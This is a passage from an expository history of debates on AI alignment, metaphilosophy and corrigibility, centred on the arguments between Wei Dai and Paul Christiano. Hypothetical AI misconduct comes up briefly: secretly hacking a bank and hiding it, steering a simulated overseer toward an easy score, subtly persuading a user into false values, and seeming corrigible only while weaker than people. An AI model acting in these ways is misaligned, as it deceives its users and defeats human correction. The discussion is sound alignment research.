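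Several people suggested that philosophy is just the study of questions that still confuse us, and that once someone finds a definite answer, the question becomes part of mathematics or science, as happened with physics, economics and psychology. Dai agreed, and thought this explained philosophy's poor reputation, since other subjects get the credit for its successes. When asked which fields had split off from philosophy in the last 150 years, commenters mentioned psychology, mathematical logic and decision theory, but disagreed about the dates. Even if Dai is right about the credit, the history is only mildly encouraging for AI, because the questions that left philosophy were mostly ones that people could settle by proof or experiment.

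Commenters also disputed Dai's claim that professional philosophers had reached a near-total consensus in favour of Bayesian updating and expected-utility maximisation. One who had talked to many philosophers guessed that 80% did not know what the terms meant. Another cited a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, but others replied that one can maximise expected utility without being a consequentialist. A philosophy graduate student said that most specialists in the theory of knowledge accept degrees of belief but doubt that Bayesian methods will help with the questions they care about.

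One reader addressed why evolved minds can do philosophy by rewriting the post's opening with "astronomy" in place of "philosophy". Our ancestors did not need to study galaxies either, but eyes that can spot a predator can also see stars. Another commenter suggested that evolution had selected people for telling stories and winning political arguments, and that such minds should be able to do philosophy "albeit not terribly well". Both suggestions favour Dai's second explanation, and I see no reason in the thread to prefer either of the others. The suggestion about political arguments should also worry anyone who hopes to copy people's philosophical ability into an AI, because winning arguments doesn't require finding the truth.

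A deeper objection was that humans may have blind spots that they cannot notice. If a flaw in someone's thinking also stops them from noticing the flaw, their philosophy will seem to be going well. Dai thought there was a reasonable chance that people have no permanent blind spots of this kind, because one general ability to philosophise might be enough to overcome them all. The other commenter thought it equally possible that people rely on many unrelated rules of thumb that never all fail at once. Dai asked what decides between the rules of thumb when they disagree, and whether that should be called philosophical ability, but they did not find an answer.

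Some readers also doubted the contrast between decision theory and ethics. A machine that wants only paperclips can be persuaded to adopt a better decision theory because it will then get more paperclips, which may create the illusion that rationality is the same for everyone. If an agent keeps losing money on bets about busy beaver numbers, perhaps money is not its goal. Dai himself was unsure, and sometimes suspected that there is an objective morality that people are too "philosophically incompetent" to find.

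He returned to the meaning of "ought" in 2011, in a comment on *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. He compared moral statements to mathematical ones, which do not mean "I would believe this if I were smarter". If the analogy holds, it would be a problem for any plan, such as coherent extrapolated volition, that defines what is good by what improved people would want. But he also thought that some uses of "ought" might mean nothing. The meaning seemed clearer to him in statements of the form "if you want X, you ought to do Y", which he thought could be turned into mathematics if there is a right decision theory. In April 2013 he connected the meaning of "ought" to metaphilosophy in the post "Normativity and Meta-Philosophy", which links back to the 2010 post. Normativity is the philosophers' word for whatever makes it true that someone ought to do or believe something.

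### Three designs for a philosophical AI

*Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (Dai 2013) recast the dilemma of 2010 as a choice between designs. Dai argued against the plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) to build a Friendly AI directly. He wanted people to make themselves smarter first. By success he meant an AI that would take over the universe and waste as little as possible of the future's potential value. Such an AI would need to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, and that depends on ethics, consciousness, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need the right decision theory and theory of knowledge, or it might keep making the same mistakes forever.

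Dai called the first design *normative AI*. The builders solve all the philosophical problems themselves and write the answers into the machine. He pointed out that philosophy moves slowly, and that the builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI could meet until the end of the universe. They could foresee some, such as what to do about minds that can be copied, but they couldn't know what they had missed.

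The builders of a *black-box metaphilosophical AI* program it to consult the minds of one or more human philosophers, or to predict what those philosophers would conclude. The builders do not try to understand philosophy themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition is roughly a plan of this kind, and Dai gave Christiano's version of indirect normativity as an example. Dai worried that something you do not understand is hard to test or repair. He also thought that such an AI would need superhuman power before it could model a philosopher well enough to get answers, by which point nobody could test it safely and it might cause a disaster before it became any good at philosophy.

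To build a *white-box metaphilosophical AI*, people would need to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising design, partly because its makers could test it at low power and slowly increase the power while checking the quality of its philosophy. So few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy that there was no strong evidence it was too hard for humans. But there was no visible progress either, and he saw little reason for optimism.

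One commenter doubted that the white-box design was possible. Derek Parfit had shown that some plausible ideas about population lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast number of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very happy people. Philosophers looked for a way out because the result seemed wrong to them, not because the argument broke a rule of logic. An algorithm meant to do philosophy as people do would need the same reactions. Its builders would have to write them in, as in a normative AI, or get them from human minds, as in a black-box one. This seems right about ethics. The commenter said the same of decision theory, where people already have an intuitive idea of what it is to win, but that is more doubtful if Dai was right that decision theory depends less on the details of human minds.

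Christiano defended the black-box approach at length. He denied that an AI of this kind must be untestable or need superhuman abilities, and asked Dai to imagine being the AI himself, working for a superintelligent alien with very different values. Christiano argued that Dai could do a good job without understanding alien philosophy, by gathering resources, avoiding anything the alien would find terrible and leaving it in control. Dai agreed that he probably could, as long as he was no smarter than the alien. But he replied that if the alien came to trust him and made him smarter than itself, he might decide that he understood its values well enough to stop asking, and be wrong in some subtle and disastrous way.

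Christiano expected a slightly weaker version of the AI to notice that danger and explain it to the aliens in time. He could not think of a flaw that would become exploitable before anyone could notice it, though he admitted that this was not very reassuring. His answer is good for flaws that an AI can recognise as flaws, but a mistaken philosophical view is harder to catch because the weaker version may hold it too. Dai replied that an AI that refers every ethical question to its overseer reveals little about how well it would answer those questions alone, and that the overseer probably does not know the answers either.

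They disagreed less about what people should do if they had unlimited time. Christiano said the safest course would then be to use no AI at all and have people think about philosophy and strategy unaided, perhaps for a very long time. He thought this was "quite an alien scenario".

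## "Philosophy with a deadline" and the first plans for deferral, 2012 to 2014

Christiano and Dai were asking what people should do if they had unlimited time. The following year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than any person. In the last chapter, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", he argued that for people who expect to run out of time, some problems are worth solving now and others can wait.

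The argument begins with Bostrom's view that the value of a discovery lies in making information available earlier, according to *Superintelligence 29*, the last post of an online reading group on the book. Suppose a philosopher solves a problem that somebody else would have solved thirty years later. She has given the world thirty extra years with the answer. If nobody uses it in that time, her work has made little difference, however hard the problem was. Bostrom quotes a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, proves two things about the winner: that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't.

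A blogger's notes on the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), quote Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human mind, would "outperform the current cast of thinkers" on fundamental questions. If such minds are coming soon, answering an old question today only gives the world the answer slightly sooner. The exceptions are questions whose answers affect whether those minds will be safe. People must answer these before the minds exist, because the answers will be worth very little afterwards.

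People who want to postpone philosophy can quote this passage, and so can people who want more of it done now, because they can agree on every step and still disagree about which questions have a deadline. Better minds would presumably handle the old problem of consciousness better, which is a reason to leave it to them. But if people are going to start replacing themselves with simulations, they need a trustworthy answer before they do. Whether metaphilosophy can wait is even harder to decide. It seems ideal to postpone because it is about as abstract as philosophy gets, but people who cannot tell a sound philosophical argument from a persuasive one may not know whether better philosophers exist yet.

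Bostrom gave priority to strategic analysis and to assembling capable people who take the future seriously. The analysis includes a search for what he called crucial considerations, ideas that could show that a seemingly helpful project does harm. Much of that search is philosophy, so he was not telling philosophers to stop.

One member of the reading group thought philosophy was the field that had fallen furthest behind, since the hardest questions in the book were about what "value" means. This reader would have liked a world dictator to slow all scientific advance until philosophy caught up, but did not say how to gain that time without one. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, doubted that there was a deadline worth planning for. In an interview that the group discussed, he compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. A reader replied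 that people would see overpopulation on Mars coming, but that the point at which work on AI safety becomes possible might be hard to recognise and might come too late.

The idea of a deadline for philosophy predates Bostrom's heading and appeared in Dai's 2010 post. By 2012, Christiano had worked out a way to postpone most of the philosophy.

### A person, a computer and a number

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made precise the strategy that Bostrom had named indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of an AI whose values depend on what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano replaced the rational agent with one particular human and the idealised conditions with a computer. He announced the work on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*, arguing that people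 facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death while "delegating whatever philosophical work we can to someone on a more relaxed schedule".

The someone is imaginary. The proposal has four parts:

1. Researchers collect detailed images of a person's brain. They define the person, H, as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
2. They define an environment, T, in which H can use a computer with unlimited speed and memory.
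3. H thinks for as long as necessary, with whatever help the computer can give, and the process then outputs a single number, U.
4. An AI in the real world tries to make U as high as possible.

Nobody has to carry out the search or build the computer. A mathematician can define the trillionth prime number and prove that it is odd without working it out. In the same way, the AI is supposed to reason about U without calculating it. One reader called the plan a baroque way to avoid solving the problem here and now, like building a city on the moon to work on global warming. Another replied that the plan didn't require building anything like that, because an AI on weak hardware could start from the definition at once.

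The AI can raise this number, even though it follows from a definition, because H has enough computing power to simulate the AI and see what it does. H returns a high number if the AI behaves well and a low one if it behaves badly. H's role is much like that of the predictor in counterfactual mugging, who pays people for what they would do. Christiano pointed out that this gives H detailed control. H could, for example, reward the AI for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

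A commenter who appears to be Dai described the plan as a trade. The AI has power over our world but cares only about the score it gets from the people in the imaginary world. Those people care about our world but cannot act in it. If all goes well, the AI turns our world into a utopia and the people give the AI a high score.

The builders would not need to know what makes a life go well, or even whether moral claims can be true. In a later comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a writer who again seems to be Dai liked Christiano's design for being more agnostic about metaethics than a newer design. Dai also used Christiano's design as the example of a black-box design in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*.

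Christiano thought the same approach might work for decision theory. An AI that values outcomes needs a theory of how to choose between actions that lead to them. Its builders could instead have it value actions directly, scoring each by how good people would judge it after long reflection, and those people would then supply the decision theory. In *Indirect decision theory*, he saw one good reason to hesitate. Pursuing good outcomes might be a useful principle for organising a whole system, and scoring actions might not replace it. He still thought people might be able to delegate decision theory to an AI.

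Christiano said that the proposal was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. Its precision also made it easier for critics to say exactly what was wrong with it.

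### Pinning down the person

Under this plan, researchers cannot postpone defining H mathematically. A model that explains the brain images perfectly may still behave differently from the person in new circumstances, and H's circumstances would be very new. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described worse possibilities. If another agent can alter the surroundings of the person the researchers are trying to define, it can control the result without the person noticing. He thought a better measure of simplicity or a more specific model of computation might fix some of these problems, but he saw no general solution.

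The AI also has to be able to use the definition. Christiano argued that people cannot calculate U either, but can still be confident that it would give a low score to torturing humans. An AI that could reason as well as they do would reach the same conclusion.

The reply, apparently also Dai's, used a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from data in a way nobody can feasibly reverse. The builders would give the AI only the hash of the brain images and add to the definition a search that recovers the images. The search could be any length, since nobody has to perform it. The new definition specifies the same person and therefore the same number, and people still know that torture would score badly. But an AI that cannot break the hash cannot learn this from the definition alone.

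Christiano's fallback was that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting one another and borrow their methods, or simply ask them. The critic answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human being, and doubted that it could form one with the computing power it would start with. The critic also objected to asking people, on the grounds that nobody knew how to formalise "torture". That objection looks weak now, because language models use the word correctly without a formal definition. The hash example still shows that a perfectly precise goal can give a machine almost no guidance.

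Christiano was also unsure whether an AI using updateless decision theory could learn about U by watching people, since it would have to draw conclusions about a piece of mathematics from observations of the world. He expected that a proper version of the theory could do this. The inference also seemed to need something like the universal prior. When a reader suggested that the AI could ask H for the right prior, another agreed but said it was not even clear what the probabilities should be about, or whether the AI should use probabilities at all. The AI would need some starting principles that were good enough to let H's research correct them. This seems the right condition for postponing any philosophical question, since the builders can start with a wrong answer as long as it doesn't stop the AI from accepting a better one.

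### A very long time alone

Readers asked who H should be. One was sure that a village fool would fail and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Another asked what would happen if the AI simulated Hitler. In 2004 Yudkowsky had refused to start from somebody's idea of a wise person, but under Christiano's proposal the builders would have to choose someone.

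They would also have to choose the conditions, and even the computer was difficult to specify. If H accidentally started a program that never stopped, the process might never output a number. Stopping every program after a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run computations of any length. A reader suggested giving the imaginary computer a device that solves the halting problem, like the aliens' black box in Dai's story. No one could build such a device, but that would not matter much because T is only a definition. The device would make U somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

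The person doing the thinking was a bigger worry than the machine. Christiano had introduced the idea with an informal example in which someone spends a hundred years on a question. One reader imagined kidnapping him, shutting him in a box and telling him to spend the rest of his life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. The reader argued that after ten years he might be mentally ill, or so resentful that he gave the wrong answer out of spite, and that a simulation of his brain would feel exactly the same way.

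Christiano replied that H would not have to live like that. With unlimited computing power, H could first create an extremely pleasant place to work, and then create some company by copying themselves, emulating other people, or simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them.

This prevents loneliness, but critics thought it made other problems worse. H might create an attractive companion and never work on the question. Small early decisions about the environment might change the course of everything that followed. H would have to organise a society of copies while keeping both their own values and the copies' values from drifting, a job that one commenter called "far too hard for one person". Someone else pointed out that a simulation of Earth would include all of Earth's suffering, and argued that no moral person would run one.

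Christiano himself mentioned a stranger way for H's values to change. On finding an infinitely powerful computer, H would quickly realise that the situation is hypothetical. Christiano said that if this happened to him, he would change his views on how much people in hypothetical situations matter. H would face the question of simulated minds right at the start and have a personal stake in the answer. The critics feared *value corruption*, in which manipulation or strange circumstances change someone's values in ways they would reject on careful reflection. Christiano's answer relies on H to notice and prevent this, which requires much of the wisdom that the long reflection was supposed to produce.

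One reader hoped that people could test the procedure before relying on it. They could try a small version with a real volunteer and an ordinary computer for a few months, but most of the objections are about what would happen to someone with unlimited power and nobody outside to talk to.

### What happens in the meantime

Deferral also leaves open what the AI should do before it knows the answer. One commenter proposed a related plan, in which the AI would hand control to a simulated research team once the team had finished its work. Until then the AI would have no human values to guide it, so it might destroy the rest of the human world while gathering the resources to run the simulation. The commenter suggested calling such systems "eventually-Friendly AI", and still counted the plan as one of three that might plausibly succeed. Another participant was less worried about destruction, arguing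 that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so gently. This participant worried mainly that, with realistic computing power, Christiano's AI would not do anything at all.

An AI that reasons about U without running the process avoids some of this danger, but it has to approximate. A later comment on *My plan for solving value loading* objected that exact predictions of very long human deliberation might be infeasible, and that specifying which approximations are valid is hard. A cautious AI would need to know which of its guesses about H's conclusions were safe to act on, without being able to ask H.

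The same commenter who had raised the hash, again apparently Dai, asked what would happen if egoism were the right morality, or if people's real values were largely selfish. The simulated people would eventually work this out, and they could then make the AI care about them instead of the biological humans who had built it. The commenter thought coherent extrapolated volition would have a similar problem. A person and their simulated copy mean different people by "me", so a copy with exactly the right selfish values would want the wrong thing. No one in the thread answered this. More time to think would not help, because the copy would not be making a mistake.

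The AI might also try to influence H. If it could make the imaginary people choose a number that was easy to maximise, it would have no reason to improve the world. The participant who raised this at first called it a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the imaginary world should take no input from the AI, and that H should be as careful about simulating the AI as about running any other dangerous AI. The first participant accepted this. The safeguard still depends on H's judgement, because H has to examine the AI at some stage to score it and must decide when that is safe.

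A later LessWrong post, *an argument against indirect normativity*, mentioned another objection but did not state it, because it involved "basilisks", a subject that Yudkowsky had banned from the site. This was the forum's name for arguments in which merely thinking about a possible future AI exposes someone to its threats. Christiano had agreed in conversation that the objection was serious. A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that blackmail could let a distant attacker take over any AI whose designers had not prepared for it, whether or not the AI's goals were indirect. Another commenter thought that the imaginary researchers could deal with any problem that people could already see, provided they refused to bargain until they understood how to do so safely, but worried more that the AI outside might lose a bargain and abandon its goal before it had worked out what the researchers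 wanted.

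## The exchange with Paul Christiano, 2014 to 2018

Christiano's 2012 proposal needed a mathematical definition of what a person would value after thinking for as long as they liked. In 2014 he proposed a design that needs no such definition, the *approval-directed agent*. In his example, before each step an AI named Arthur estimates how highly a person named Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

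As in the 2012 plan, the builders can leave moral questions open. If one comes up, Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of at that point, which may be to stop and ask him. People could start using AI before they had finished their philosophy if they could supervise it one decision at a time. Over the next four years, Dai and Christiano argued about whether that would be enough.

### Approval instead of goals

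An AI that pursues a goal may never correct a mistake in that goal. Christiano thought the same might be true of a bad decision theory, a bad prior or a bad attitude towards infinite quantities. Dai had been finding flaws of this kind for years. Arthur can correct any of these mistakes if Hugh would approve, and on the same condition can even replace Hugh with a better overseer. Christiano also expected errors in Arthur's design to do less harm. If Hugh were too apathetic to examine the options properly, Arthur would do careless work and somebody would soon notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

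The drawback is that Arthur can do no better than Hugh can judge. In chess, it would play moves that look good to Hugh and pass over a brilliant move if Hugh could not see why it was good. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a weak AI and an ordinary overseer and strengthening both together, with each overseer approving the next. In the 2012 plan, a person might think for so long, in such strange surroundings, that their priorities changed. The newer approach also reduced this danger, because it is much easier to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

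Hugh's ratings still have to reflect what matters, and how much. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings depend on the stakes. If he would rate another route 0.999 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it is not, that route has an expected rating of just over 0.999, and Arthur stays off the bridge.

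Everyone agrees that a fatal crash is much worse than a short delay. But if a plan involves running simulations that may or may not be conscious, Hugh has to decide how much that possibility should count against the plan, and there is no agreed way to decide this. The design does not need a complete theory of value, but Hugh still has to be roughly right about the questions that come up.

### Dai's forecast

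The exchange most relevant to timing began in September 2016, in the comments on a post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong 2016) was about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. In the cooperative version (CIRL), a person and an AI work towards a goal that only the person knows.

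Behaviour does not settle what people value. As one commenter pointed out, people might like apples, or they might only act as if they do because they are irrational, and watching them would never show which. The AI needs some theory of how people are irrational, and a bad theory can make it badly misjudge what they value. In one of Armstrong's examples, somebody threatens a person with a gun and orders them to say they are perfectly happy. An AI that assumes people are always rational will conclude that this person enjoys being threatened. Armstrong thought the AI would have to do moral philosophy just as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what "just as a human would" means.

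Dai replied that he had seen few people outside a small circle acknowledge this part of the problem, and asked whether the researchers who proposed these methods understood it. An anonymous commenter, "IAFF-User-180", who had worked a little on inverse reinforcement learning, answered that the method had the more modest purpose of learning people's short-term practical preferences. The AI would then help people with essentially everything, including deciding when to keep their options open and designing the next generation of AI. The commenter did not think many people regarded moral philosophy as a separate activity that would benefit less from this help.

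That worried Dai, who expected AI to help first and most with the activities that people understand best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, finding proofs and playing chess. Moral philosophy would be among the last to benefit much, because it is hard to say what people are doing when they try to work out their values, or even how they would recognise a correct answer. Until then, Dai wrote, the whole system of people and AI would be built around a person who did not know their own values or how to find them, or who wrongly thought they did, as he suspected was true of most of the world's population. AI has since become very good at mathematics, as he expected, while people still disagree about how to grade it at moral philosophy.

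Christiano replied that he was fairly sure people should treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems. More tentatively, he thought that philosophical errors would do only modest harm in total over the next "subjective century", and that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed up different kinds of work. He said that if he changed his mind about either of these two points, he might become more enthusiastic about philosophy as a research project.

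### Testing Christiano's reply

Control and philosophy are separate problems only if people can keep correcting the AI after they build it. Christiano was arguing against an older view, that builders must settle many philosophical questions first because the AI will lock in their answers. If people can correct the AI later, one group can work on control now while another takes its time over philosophy. If they can't, a philosophical mistake becomes an engineering mistake, as Yudkowsky had feared in 2001. Christiano's firmest claim therefore depends on corrigibility, and in 2018 he agreed that nobody had yet defined that concept precisely or found a way of training AI that would guarantee it.

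Even if researchers can divide the work, a well-controlled AI would speed up technology, and people would have to act on philosophical questions sooner. Dai did not object to Christiano's choice of work, though, and said he knew of nothing more productive for Christiano to do. He was concerned about researchers who seemed to think that people have well-defined values and merely pursue them irrationally, and about policymakers who might believe those researchers.

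The claim about how much would be lost is harder to check because Christiano gave no estimate. He granted that people might lose something by not knowing how to trade off haste against the risk of extinction, how to bargain well or how to deal with strange possibilities in physics. Most wrong answers to such questions would do limited damage in a hundred years if people could revise them afterwards, but some could not be revised, such as a population's decision to replace itself with unconscious programs, which would take well under a century to carry out.

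Christiano presumably used "subjective" to mean a century's worth of thinking and change, rather than a hundred calendar years. On AXRP in 2021, he said he expected changes that now take decades to take a couple of years, and then perhaps a couple of months. He expected little calendar time to pass before then, but a great deal of thinking by AI systems. If so, a subjective century might be over in a few years, and people would have much less time for philosophy than the phrase suggests.

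Dai's forecast of uneven progress was better than the reason he gave for it. By 2016 neural networks could already recognise faces and translate languages, although nobody could write down how people do either. The networks had plenty of examples with correct answers to learn from. Christiano later offered an explanation that fits these cases better, in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong 2018). He wrote that AI's advantage over humans might be greatest at tasks with rapid feedback, called this problem especially important, and said that moral and philosophical competence was related to it. Work on population ethics, for example, gets no rapid feedback. Dai and Christiano therefore seem to have disagreed more about how large the gap would be than about whether it would exist.

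### Philosophy inside the AI's values

Vladimir Nesov suggested a way around the forecast in the same 2016 thread. He agreed that an AI would need to take philosophical difficulties into account, and that people would very likely take far too long to formulate them. But he saw no need to finish the philosophy before building the AI. Its values could refer to the conclusions of simulated people, much as in Christiano's 2012 proposal, so that the investigation would take place "inside AI's values".

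For this to work, the AI's values must be able to represent whatever the investigation finds. Suppose the builders have the AI calculate value only by adding up how well each life goes. If the imaginary philosophers conclude that the pattern of a whole history also matters, the AI could not act on their answer. Nesov therefore wanted researchers to work out what kind of thing an AI's values are, in terms general enough to allow for unexpected philosophical progress. This would be a smaller job than solving ethics, but it is still philosophy, and people would have to do it before building the AI.

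Christiano described another version, which he attributed to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop the cooperative method. He had discussed it with Russell only once and warned that he might have misunderstood. On this view, people have preferences about how to think through moral questions, and an AI should learn those preferences and then reason in the way people would endorse. Christiano found this very reasonable. The AI would not have to learn someone's opinions on population ethics directly, but the approach assumes that people have fairly definite preferences about method, and many probably don't.

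### The basin of attraction

Much of Christiano's case now depended on whether people could keep correcting an AI they had not built quite right. In *Corrigibility* (Christiano 2017), he argued that they could, and defined the term broadly. A corrigible AI, in his sense, accepts correction, keeps people informed, and helps them check whether they built the right AI, make better decisions, clarify their preferences and stay in control of their resources.

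Christiano expected an AI that followed the short-term preferences of its overseer, Hugh, to be corrigible because Hugh would want it to be. It would switch off when Hugh pressed the button because Hugh preferred that. It would not need to know much about people to predict that they dislike being lied to. But an AI that accepted correction only as a means to some long-term goal could become Hugh's adversary if its idea of the goal differed even slightly from his.

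Christiano's central claim was that a roughly corrigible AI would help to make itself more so. Most agents, he argued, would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, and would pass on any distortion in them. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share Hugh's preferences, including those it did not yet understand. It would know that its understanding of them was approximate and that Hugh would want it to be better. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had relied on a similar motive.

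Christiano said the starting points from which this works form a broad basin of attraction. He thought other writers imagined AI development as a walk along a balance beam, where any false step is fatal, and he compared it instead to walking along the bottom of a ravine. In his view, builders would have to get close enough to corrigibility, but they would not need an AI that exactly shared humanity's values or philosophical views.

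Yudkowsky did not want to rely on corrigibility unless people could state it simply enough to check it themselves. He feared that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and do something extreme. Christiano replied that the AI would not treat corrigibility as a principle to reconsider. The AI would learn corrigibility from people who supervised its reasoning step by step, and this would affect how it reasoned about everything. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance.

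The argument is most convincing for mistakes that Hugh would want to fix. If the AI wrongly thinks he wants to be flattered, he can tell it to stop. But if Hugh and the AI both believe simulated people cannot suffer, neither has any reason to look for the error, and each new AI may act on that belief more efficiently than the last.

### Learning in small pieces

In 2018 Dai questioned whether an AI could safely learn to be corrigible. By then Christiano planned to use *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving each part to an AI assistant. Engineers then train a new AI to give the same answers as the person and assistants together, and use copies of it as the assistants in the next round. Christiano also proposed showing each person only a small piece of the problem, because a long or strange message might manipulate its reader.

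Dai compared this to asking a good translator to work one word at a time. Translators use much of their knowledge only when they read a whole sentence in context, and they could not write it all down. He thought helpfulness was similar. To be corrigible himself, he would form a picture of the user, work out what the request meant and weigh it against the user's morals, while keeping the user in control. People who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. The AI might learn from outsiders instead, but long exchanges could corrupt them and short ones would leave out the same knowledge. Dai saw no clear way for an AI to learn corrigibility safely.

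Christiano thought this objection was reasonable but not decisive. For translation, he suggested asking what each phrase could mean and how plausible each combination of meanings was, and then repeating the process on smaller phrases. Dai answered that the AI might then have to learn linguistics to translate, even though existing systems had learned to translate without it. Christiano agreed that, as a general constraint on the method, learning all the smaller tasks must not be much harder than learning the original one.

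They also found that they meant different things by "corrigible". Dai had assumed it included a nearly human ability to understand the user. His example of failure was an AI that he asked to make him some money and that secretly hacked into his bank because it did not know this was against his morals. Christiano called that a lack of competence, which he thought builders could probably avoid. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew Dai would object. In a note he later added to his post, Dai said he had not used the word quite as Christiano did.

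Christiano applied the same distinction to an AI that runs simulations full of suffering without recognising that they matter. He said it might destroy a great deal of value but would not be behaving incorrigibly. The distinction makes sense, but the cases also differ in how far the user can correct the mistake. The user can find out about the bank, return the money and tell the AI never to do it again. No correction can undo the suffering in the simulations, and people who also don't recognise that the simulations matter may never see anything to correct.

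Christiano accepted that, under his method, moral progress might slow down relative to other kinds of progress because nobody could automate it. He was aiming for a world in which an AI could at least have a coherent conversation with people about that risk and act sensibly given its limits. He also asked why Dai singled out philosophy and the learning of values, when AI might fail to copy thousands of other important human abilities, such as negotiating treaties or making laws.

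Dai answered, in what he described as fresh thinking, that other abilities have substitutes. An AI without a lawmaker's instincts might manage by predicting the consequences of different laws, or by reasoning its way to a better method. But it cannot choose between consequences without the right values, and it cannot judge a new method of reasoning without some competence in philosophy. This is a good reason to treat values and philosophical competence as special, although it does not show that an AI would need to surpass people in them.

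### "Trying to do what H wants"

The confusion over words led Christiano to write *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which defines intent alignment as an AI trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI may also misunderstand instructions, make moral errors or accidentally build an unaligned AI. Christiano did not make avoiding these mistakes part of the definition because he thought most of them were much less urgent and that preventing them would take very different techniques.

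During the discussion with Dai, he offered a list of test cases. In one, an AI understands consciousness no better than people do, and knows it. Under pressure from competitors, it takes a risk and runs simulations that people would later regard as a catastrophe. In another, an AI fails to notice a counterintuitive moral argument for developing as fast as possible, and so loses half the value of the universe. One reader had classed every case as an alignment failure, and expected an AI that was trying to do the right thing to make some such mistake by default, unless it was also good at working out what was right.

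Christiano answered that it is much easier to see that a decision is dangerous than to make it well. Choosing the right permanent agreement with a rival might take great sophistication, but noticing that a permanent agreement is a big deal takes very little philosophy. A cautious AI could therefore avoid many disasters by waiting or asking. This is probably the best reply to Dai's worry about competence. It works less well if waiting also puts the AI at a disadvantage, as it does for the AI with competitors, or if nobody recognises a moral question.

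Dai also objected to Christiano's use of the name "alignment". People at MIRI had used it for a wider set of problems, so readers might think Christiano claimed to be solving all of them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, for example, wanted the word to cover using AI for an ambitious purpose without accidentally causing anything terrible by the operator's own standards. Christiano answered that he had adopted "alignment" after an email discussion that Bensinger started, and that he had thought the group favoured a meaning close to his.

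Christiano's narrow definition treats as matters of competence both helping people to understand their values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai thought some of these problems were just as urgent as getting the AI's motives right, and he felt that using Christiano's definition also meant accepting Christiano's priorities.

Christiano admitted that "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying". He said he meant some idealised version of H's wants that was hard to define, and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. His definition of alignment therefore still requires some philosophy. A human assistant can manage without a theory of what an employer really wants because the employer usually knows, or can work it out when asked. The problem is difficult when H does not know either.

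### Where the two agreed

In April 2018, in the comments on Armstrong's post about the limits of corrigibility, Armstrong and Dai pressed Christiano on how an AI should treat someone whose values are unsettled. Armstrong imagined an ageing billionaire who asks his valet to teach him what makes a good charity. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, the greatest benefit per dollar or the needs of the billionaire's own community. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague values but also change them. Armstrong doubted that anyone could say which choice was corrigible without first working out what the billionaire truly valued.

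Christiano proposed that a user who suspects manipulation could test for it by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If the AI says that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency, unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies, which would be an unmistakable failure of corrigibility.

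Dai replied by describing an AI that passes the test. It tells the user openly that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, they should probably adopt some new value, and it offers to go through the arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to be clear also make it very persuasive. The user asks all the right questions and still ends up convinced of something false. From then on, the AI faithfully serves a person with the wrong value. Christiano agreed that an AI should be corrigible to the current user rather than to their past self. Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin of attraction.

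Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted people to be no worse off than if they had reflected in the ordinary way, and he did not expect any AI to eliminate moral error. Dai said he wanted an AI that was as competent in philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, not one that eliminated moral error. Dai's request fits Christiano's standard, because people who reflect in the ordinary way do not have a superhumanly persuasive partner with mediocre philosophical judgement.

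Dai then listed three problems that corrigibility leaves open:

1. How can people guard against changes in their values that AI causes?
2. What should an AI do when users have little idea of how they want their values to develop?
3. How can AI become competent at helping people with moral questions?

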